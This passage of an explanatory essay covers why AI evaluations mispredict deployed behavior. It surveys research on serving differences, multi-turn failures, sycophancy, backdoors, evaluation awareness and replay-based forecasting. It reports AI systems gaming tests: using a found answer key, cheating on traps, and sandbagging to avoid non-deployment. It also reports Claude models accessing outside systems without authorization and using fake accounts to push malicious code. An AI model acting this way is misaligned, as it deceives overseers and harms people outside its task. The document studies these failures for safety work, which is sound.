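These were bugs, and Anthropic fixed them. But a model's behavior can also depend on which serving program runs it, even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on six programs, using the same prompts and the same type of graphics card. They set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time, which avoids the batch effects on arithmetic. Two of the models scored as follows on GSM8K, a set of school math problems:

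| Serving program | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (the reference) | 90.8% | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| SGLang | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| llama.cpp | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 90.5% | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 90.8% | 61.9% |

The choice of program hardly changed Qwen3 4B's score but moved the DeepSeek model's by up to 16.6 points. Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to default settings, which an operator can correct, and partly to rounding differences caused by speed optimizations. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also varied by 8.9 points between programs. A developer who tests refusals on one program therefore can't assume the same result on another.

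A model's text can change much more often than its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching only the code for attention, one of the model's main calculations, within a single serving program changed the output on 39% to 55% of prompts. Software that only formats the prompt can also affect the results. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested very small models without any sampling. Adding LangChain, a popular layer for building applications, shifted a Llama model's scores by an average of 4.9 points, although the weights and generating code stayed the same.

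Most people who use an open-weight model get it from a hosting company, which chooses the software that runs it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the output of 31 hosted versions of Llama models, from nine companies, with that of the weights Meta had published. A third of them deviated, according to a later paper, *One Token Is Enough* (2026). Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. A deviation doesn't necessarily mean lower quality, though. *DiFR* (2025) found similar differences among hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and notes that a harmless choice, such as a different chat template, can cause them.

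Some deviations do lower quality. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. On the AIME 2025 math competition, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. Six were faster versions that mostly stored the model's numbers at lower precision, and they averaged nine points below the others. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the faster versions also scored 5.5 points lower on a set of 500 math problems.

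In other cases the host or the customer has set something up wrongly. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints to wrong sampling settings, so its own service now enforces the correct settings. Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts, and it has released a set of tests that hosts can run.

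Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the host as the biggest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with an established one. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of the same model also differ in how long an input they accept and how they report errors. If the shop tests its assistant at one host and then moves to a cheaper one, it should repeat the tests.

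### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code again, but this time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so testing the models there would have missed the problems.

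On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium, and the company restored the higher default on April 7. The tests had correctly predicted a small drop in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it.

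The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in each new request for the model to use. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic intended to delete this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

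Like the Patriot's clock error, this fault doesn't show up in short tests that start fresh. The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

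Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. This is only one case, but it suggests that reading the code can reveal a fault that ordinary test runs miss.

On April 16, Anthropic made Claude Code less wordy by adding a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. Seeing the drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, though the drop was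 small and appeared on only one of many evaluations.

Neither the evaluations nor staff use reproduced any of these problems at first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company initially implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every system prompt change, and release risky changes gradually.

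The effect of a harness can be much larger than 3%. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Users' settings also matter. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted people's files. The deletions happened most often when users had given the coding agent full access to their computer and turned off its sandbox. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake.

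### When the request arrives in pieces

Even if the servers and settings match, a real conversation may develop differently from a scripted one. Many tests put everything the model needs into one message, while a customer of the shop is more likely to write "I want my money back", give the order number when asked, and mention only later that they paid partly by gift card.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this difference. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task and split each into pieces. One math problem became five messages, starting with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and adding one fact at a time. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As a check, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. They tested 15 models,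 with ten runs in each condition. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on four of the tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Querying a database | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Calling software tools | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Solving math problems | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

Across all models and tasks, performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces of the instructions arrived one at a time. When the pieces came together as a list, performance stayed at 95% of its original level, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over a conversation rather than from rewording them.

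The models also became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th) on the same instruction. The good runs got 16% worse, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and keep building on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the gap for GPT-4o from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the whole instruction at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation. Repeating all the facts in a last message helped, but GPT-4o still did worse than when it received them together at the start.

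The simulated users weren't realistic, and it's hard to tell which way this biases the result. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse, because the simulated users always supplied all the facts in the end. But a real user may notice a wrong answer and object to it.

The cause is also disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. The cause matters less for forecasting than for finding a remedy, since a test with complete instructions will be too optimistic either way. The models in the original experiment are now old, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that frontier models still show the gap. They trained several small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the problem can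 be reduced.

### When the customer words it differently

Wording can matter even in a single message. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). They wrote yes/no questions about topics such as hobbies and health, then turned each into statements that made the same claim. They tried these on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other language models graded the answers. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, while answers to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale, according to UK AISI's summary of the study, *Ask Don't Tell*. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. A test that used only questions would therefore have missed nearly all of the sycophancy.

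*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found that changing one word in a question can greatly change how often models agree. The study asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers. On average, the models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time and with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept.

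Many newer models resist the "right?" version. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 32 points less often than with a neutral question, but agreed with the "maybe?" version 14 points more often. When users said they had already settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, 105 of the 106 models agreed more than with the neutral question. Parikh warns that a test with one fixed phrasing could make a model look free of sycophancy when it is still sycophantic with other phrasings. The shop could have the same problem if all its test customers ask "Has my refund gone through?" and some real ones write "I think my refund has gone through."

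### Testing one system and releasing another

Both postmortems come from Anthropic, but other companies have had similar problems. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on an investigation into complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The team found several smaller faults rather than a single large cause. It also found that new features such as compaction, which shortens the history of a long session, had encouraged shifts in behavior. At least one fault outlasted the investigation. Fitch, a Codex user, describes a bug that gave the programs Codex launched different environment settings from the user's own. The bug appeared only in the released version on computers set up in certain ways. It first shipped on October 1, 2025, and Fitch reported it in January 2026.

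In most of these cases, testers ran a different system from the one users had. They used a correctly configured server, a session that had never sat idle, or a request that was complete from the start. The brevity instruction is a partial exception, because Anthropic tested the same instruction it released, but on too narrow a range of tasks.

If the shop's host lowers the default reasoning effort two months after release, customers will be using a version of the assistant that the team has never tested.

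## What if a model's behavior depends on something tests lack?

In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles (model years 2009 to 2016) with software that could recognize an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. US law prohibits such software, known as a defeat device.

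Repeating the official test would have given another clean result, because it would have recreated the conditions that the software detected. By the rule of three, a thousand clean repeats would have correctly shown that the cars fail fewer than 0.3% of official tests. Measuring the cars on the road exposed the problem. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the announcement from California's air regulator, credits researchers at West Virginia University, whose measurements raised questions about the cars' emissions. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen then admitted what the software did.

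The Patriot's clock error also depended on something short tests lacked, a long uptime, but not on whether the system was being tested. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently because they were being tested. Volkswagen's engineers intended this, but a language model can learn a similar response to tests during training without anyone intending it.

Suppose every order number in the shop's sandbox begins with TEST, and the model checks refunds more carefully when an order number has that prefix. The team would then measure only the more careful behavior. Tests could also miss a behavior set off by a deployment-only trigger, which is a condition present in real use but absent from tests.

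### Two models with the same average

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, set out the logic of this gap. If P(T) is the average rate of a behavior in test-like contexts and P(D) is its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble real use, the Evaluation Differential is

ED = P(T) − P(D)

Each behavior has its own differential, so a model can have a large one for honesty and none for arithmetic. The scoring also has to be equally strict in both contexts, because a grader that is harsher on transcripts that look like tests will create a differential even when the model behaves the same way in both.

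An averaged score can't identify the differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models and a test that draws half its contexts from each group. Let the behavior be following the shop's refund policy:

| | Test-like contexts | Deployment-like contexts | Average | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Both models score 50%, and more runs would only make that figure more precise. But model A never follows the policy with real customers, while model B follows it half the time. To distinguish the models, the testers have to report results for the two groups separately. A team that uses only test-like contexts knows even less, because it measures P(T) but not P(D).

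The second example in the paper concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the deployed rate is

P(D) = P(T) − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The claim is false, even though the test result appears to leave a comfortable margin. Any claim that the deployed rate is at most τ fails whenever ED is below P(T) − τ, which here is −5 points.

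A test with no failures leaves much less room for behavior to differ in deployment. If the shop sees no failures and can tolerate one in 10,000, its claim is wrong if the failure rate in deployment is just over 0.01 percentage points higher than in the test. To rule that out, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure in deployment-like contexts, and those runs would make the original test almost unnecessary.

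The definition makes no assumption about why the behavior differs. Vishwarupe and colleagues count the gap in sycophancy between questions and statements as the same kind of problem, even though it can arise without the model recognizing a test. They also point out that some contrived test scenarios have no counterpart in real use. Nobody can measure P(D) for these scenarios, so they recommend treating claims based on them as undetermined.

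### Triggers that the testers don't know

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The shop might get one by downloading a model that a stranger fine-tuned for customer service.

Sampling is a poor way to find an unknown trigger. Suppose the trigger is one sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, and a team that tried a million every second would need about 317 years to try them all. Near misses don't help forecast the risk either, because a conversation with three of the four words may be as safe as one with none.

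The rule of three still applies to ordinary customers. If 1,000 realistic conversations show no sign of the backdoor, the trigger probably turns up in fewer than 0.3% of ordinary customers' conversations. But someone who planted the backdoor can send the trigger as often as they like, so its frequency among ordinary customers doesn't indicate how much harm the backdoor could do.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier such that a tester who sees only the model's outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained version. The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and, as is standard in cryptography, that secure digital signatures exist. For some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to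 a tester who has the weights and training data, but that proof needs stronger assumptions and does not cover today's language models. These results rule out a general method that would find every backdoor by testing, but they do not imply that any particular model has a backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code normally but insert vulnerabilities when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. The hidden behavior survived, most persistently in the largest models. In one kind of training, testers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model against them. This tended to teach the model to respond more precisely to the real cue, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the cue appeared. The researchers deliberately trained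 in the hidden behavior, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behavior, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Testers are more likely to find such a dependence if they can look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams tried to identify a secret goal that a model had learned. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it prompts failed. Their task was easier than finding a backdoor, because the model had the same goal in every conversation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for backdoors in language models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples that planted them, and the scanner can extract those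 examples. It might not work on a dependence that a model learned without such examples.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Many researchers now worry less about planted triggers than about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The term covers several things that don't always occur together. A model may be able to tell tests from real conversations when asked, yet never consider the question otherwise. It may mention in its reasoning that it suspects a test, or it may recognize one without mentioning it. This awareness affects the shop's forecast only if it changes the model's behavior.

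*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. The scores are AUROCs, meaning the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones.

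These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on which model's transcripts are being judged. All the models rated Claude Opus 4.5's real conversations the least test-like, so part of the apparent awareness may be a reaction to writing style. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

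Testers can make a test harder to tell from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers logged their colleagues' use of Claude Code and had a model summarize each task. They reran the tasks in a simulation that closely copied Claude Code's tools and prompts, with another model playing the user and the tools. When they showed models a real session beside a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

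All the models did better when the simulated task was unusual. The study mainly tested whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research, and those scenarios still looked more like tests than real coding sessions did. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from suspicion caused by the task. If real users set the same odd task, the model would presumably be just as suspicious in deployment, so suspicion of the task need not make the prediction less accurate. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking tool does, because real users won't have that tool.

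Partial recognition of tests matters much less than near-perfect recognition, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction b of the conversations it classifies as real, and in no others. Suppose also that it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. It then misbehaves in 0.2b of test runs and 0.9b of real conversations, so the tests underestimate the deployed rate by a factor of 4.5. After 1,000 clean runs, the shop's upper limit would rise from 0.3% to 1.35%. If the model recognized 99% of tests, the factor would be 90 and the limit 27%. If it recognized all of them, no number of clean runs would put a limit on the deployed rate.

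Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Their scenarios could not rule out that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it, or only after some other trigger.

### What models write and what they may notice

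A model's statement that it may be in a test is the easiest sign of awareness to count. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such a statement in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

A model can mention being tested less often than an older one and still be better at recognizing tests, so a fall in the rate of such mentions doesn't necessarily show that tests have become more convincing or that newer models are less suspicious. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6. The share of tests in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. But when the testers asked afterwards, the share the model identified as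 tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

OpenAI studied where such statements come from in o3, one of its reasoning models. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. OpenAI also tracked metagaming, its term for a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of this training and release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to leave metagaming out of what it writes.

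Other researchers look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work at Anthropic with natural language autoencoders, which translate that activity into text. The text suggested that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The work did not measure whether the model behaved differently when it thought it was being tested.

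The highest figures so far are for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made the behavior better or worse.

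It is unclear how far such readings can be trusted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models using a probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal state. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no written sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe barely predicted which prompts led to answers that did. Its correlation with the written signs never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models, a random direction in the internal state predicted them as well or better.

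This could mean that the models recognize tests without saying so, or that the probe responds to something simpler, such as the neat phrasing of benchmark questions. There is some evidence that the probe detects more than phrasing. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal states of three of the models towards the "evaluator" side, those models more often wrote about being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model for which they had a better idea of the right answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. Then they tried to predict the sign from the model's internal state using ten probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates states into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about such states. None of these did reliably better than chance, although the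 researchers consider this an easy case. (They did not try the autoencoders that Anthropic used.)

The section sign also indicated which tests the model recognized. It appeared on 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but on only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It appeared on 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts, a higher rate than on HarmBench. This model, at least, seems to recognize exam questions much more readily than safety tests. When the researchers told the model it was being evaluated, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%.

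### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to add or remove that awareness and keep the rest of the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, did this in scenarios that tempt a model to act covertly. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that removing the models' reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it made them less common. The experiment followed training against scheming, which had reduced covert actions but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the reduction seems to have come from that awareness.

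The results don't show how often the models would act covertly in real use, because a test differs from deployment in other ways even when the models no longer suspect they are being tested.

Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small effects on the answers. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who changed models' awareness internally and found that the size and direction of the effect on behavior varied from model to model.

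The effect of telling a model that it is being tested can change sharply from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If the runs without the line stand in for real use, the runs with it understate cheating by 27 percentage points for the newer model and 4 for the older one.

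The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and these figures come from one artificial task. The same post also compares two models on a set of such traps, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. If so, a developer who relied on the traps would have expected the model to be much more honest with users than it was.

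A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is in a test. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 learned that a high score would keep it from being deployed. Between the end of ability training and release, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share in which the model misbehaved by deliberately scoring low rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Across several scenarios, OpenAI found that metagaming accompanied both good and bad behavior.

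Awareness of being tested can also inflate ability scores. BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard web research questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Customers' questions have no answer key, so the benchmark overestimated the model's research ability on those items.

A model can mistake a real situation for a test, which may be the most worrying case for a deployed agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million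 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. The incidents suggest that it is risky to excuse bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model knew it wasn't real, because a deployed model can wrongly believe it is in a test.

When nobody has varied whether models are aware of being tested, even experts who know the models well can disagree about what better results mean. While UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to get malicious code past a real developer, using fake accounts to apply pressure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation was the reason. Rerunning the same evaluation on the newer models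 would not settle the question, because good results would fit both explanations.

### What if we know which way the test is biased?

A biased test can still be useful if we know the direction of the bias, as Vishwarupe and colleagues accept. If the test makes a failure more likely than real use does, the differential is positive and the test rate is an upper limit on the deployed rate. The shop could aim for this by testing with angry customers and unreliable tools. If the test makes a failure less likely, the test rate is a lower limit, so any failures in the test are more worrying. For example, Fable 5.2 still cheated 7% of the time after reading that the task was part of a benchmark.

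Knowing the size of the bias helps even more. Suppose the shop has good evidence that its differential lies between −0.2 and 0 percentage points. If 1,000 test runs produce no false refunds, the upper limit on the false refund rate is 0.3% in tests and therefore 0.5% in deployment. This limit is looser than before but still informative.

The evidence for the direction is often weak because it usually comes from another model or another task, and the results above don't transfer well. The line about a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1 but had a large effect on the next version. Recognizing a test made o3 more cautious in some scenarios and led it to underperform in others. An average differential can also hide opposite effects. If it is +10 points on half of the tasks and −10 on the rest, the average is zero, and a team that relied on it would be off by 10 points on both halves.

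The argument is strongest when testers make conditions harder in a way that doesn't depend on what the model believes. A refund tool that times out gives the assistant more chances to make a mistake, whether or not it suspects a test. But very harsh conditions may look artificial, and a model that notices may become more careful. The shop would have to check, with the model it plans to release, that its difficult conversations produce more failures than ordinary ones.

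### How METR weighed the uncertainty

In March 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, about Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over the company's alignment assessment, the tests meant to find out whether the model pursues goals of its own. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened that assessment.

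Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models. It argues, partly on the basis of such an assessment, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It argues separately that the expected harm is low from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

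METR's reviewers responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

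The reviewers' reasoning avoids much of the problem of test awareness, because how a model would behave when it believed nobody was watching matters less if it can't carry out a catastrophic plan. But estimates of what a model can do also come from tests, and a model might deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic includes this in its own list of limitations, saying that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The reasoning also applies only to the models METR considered, so a more capable model would need a new argument.

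## How well does replaying real conversations predict behavior after release?

Deployment simulation makes a test more realistic by having the new model write the next answer in real past conversations. If 20 of 100,000 new answers contain a false claim, the developer forecasts about the same rate after release.

Williams and colleagues used replayed conversations to forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5 models would behave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. For GPT-5.4, the newest model they checked, 15 of 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. But overall the forecasts did no better than assuming that nothing would change, and one was 21 times too low.

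### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model answer each message, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
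4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and report how far off the forecast was.

Each replay covers a single answer, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

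The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviors, of which 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers.

The researchers compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that each behavior will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They converted scores on this test into predicted rates by fitting a line to earlier models' scores and real rates. The test covers only nine of the 20 behaviors.

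The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind, but a launch decision would require forecasts made before release.

### Right about direction, less reliable about rates

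Forecasting whether a behavior will become more or less common is easier than forecasting its rate. For the nine behaviors that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over three releases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

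Much of that gap comes from extremist content. Challenging Prompts recorded none from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which accounts for three of its six misses. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

A developer also can't know before release which behaviors will change a lot. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, but in three of those cases the real rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

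Predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall compare two replays, one with each model, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. The same error does not cancel out in a forecast of the rate itself. The replays put harassment at about 37 per 100,000 answers for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56 and 63.

Here are six of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

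| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

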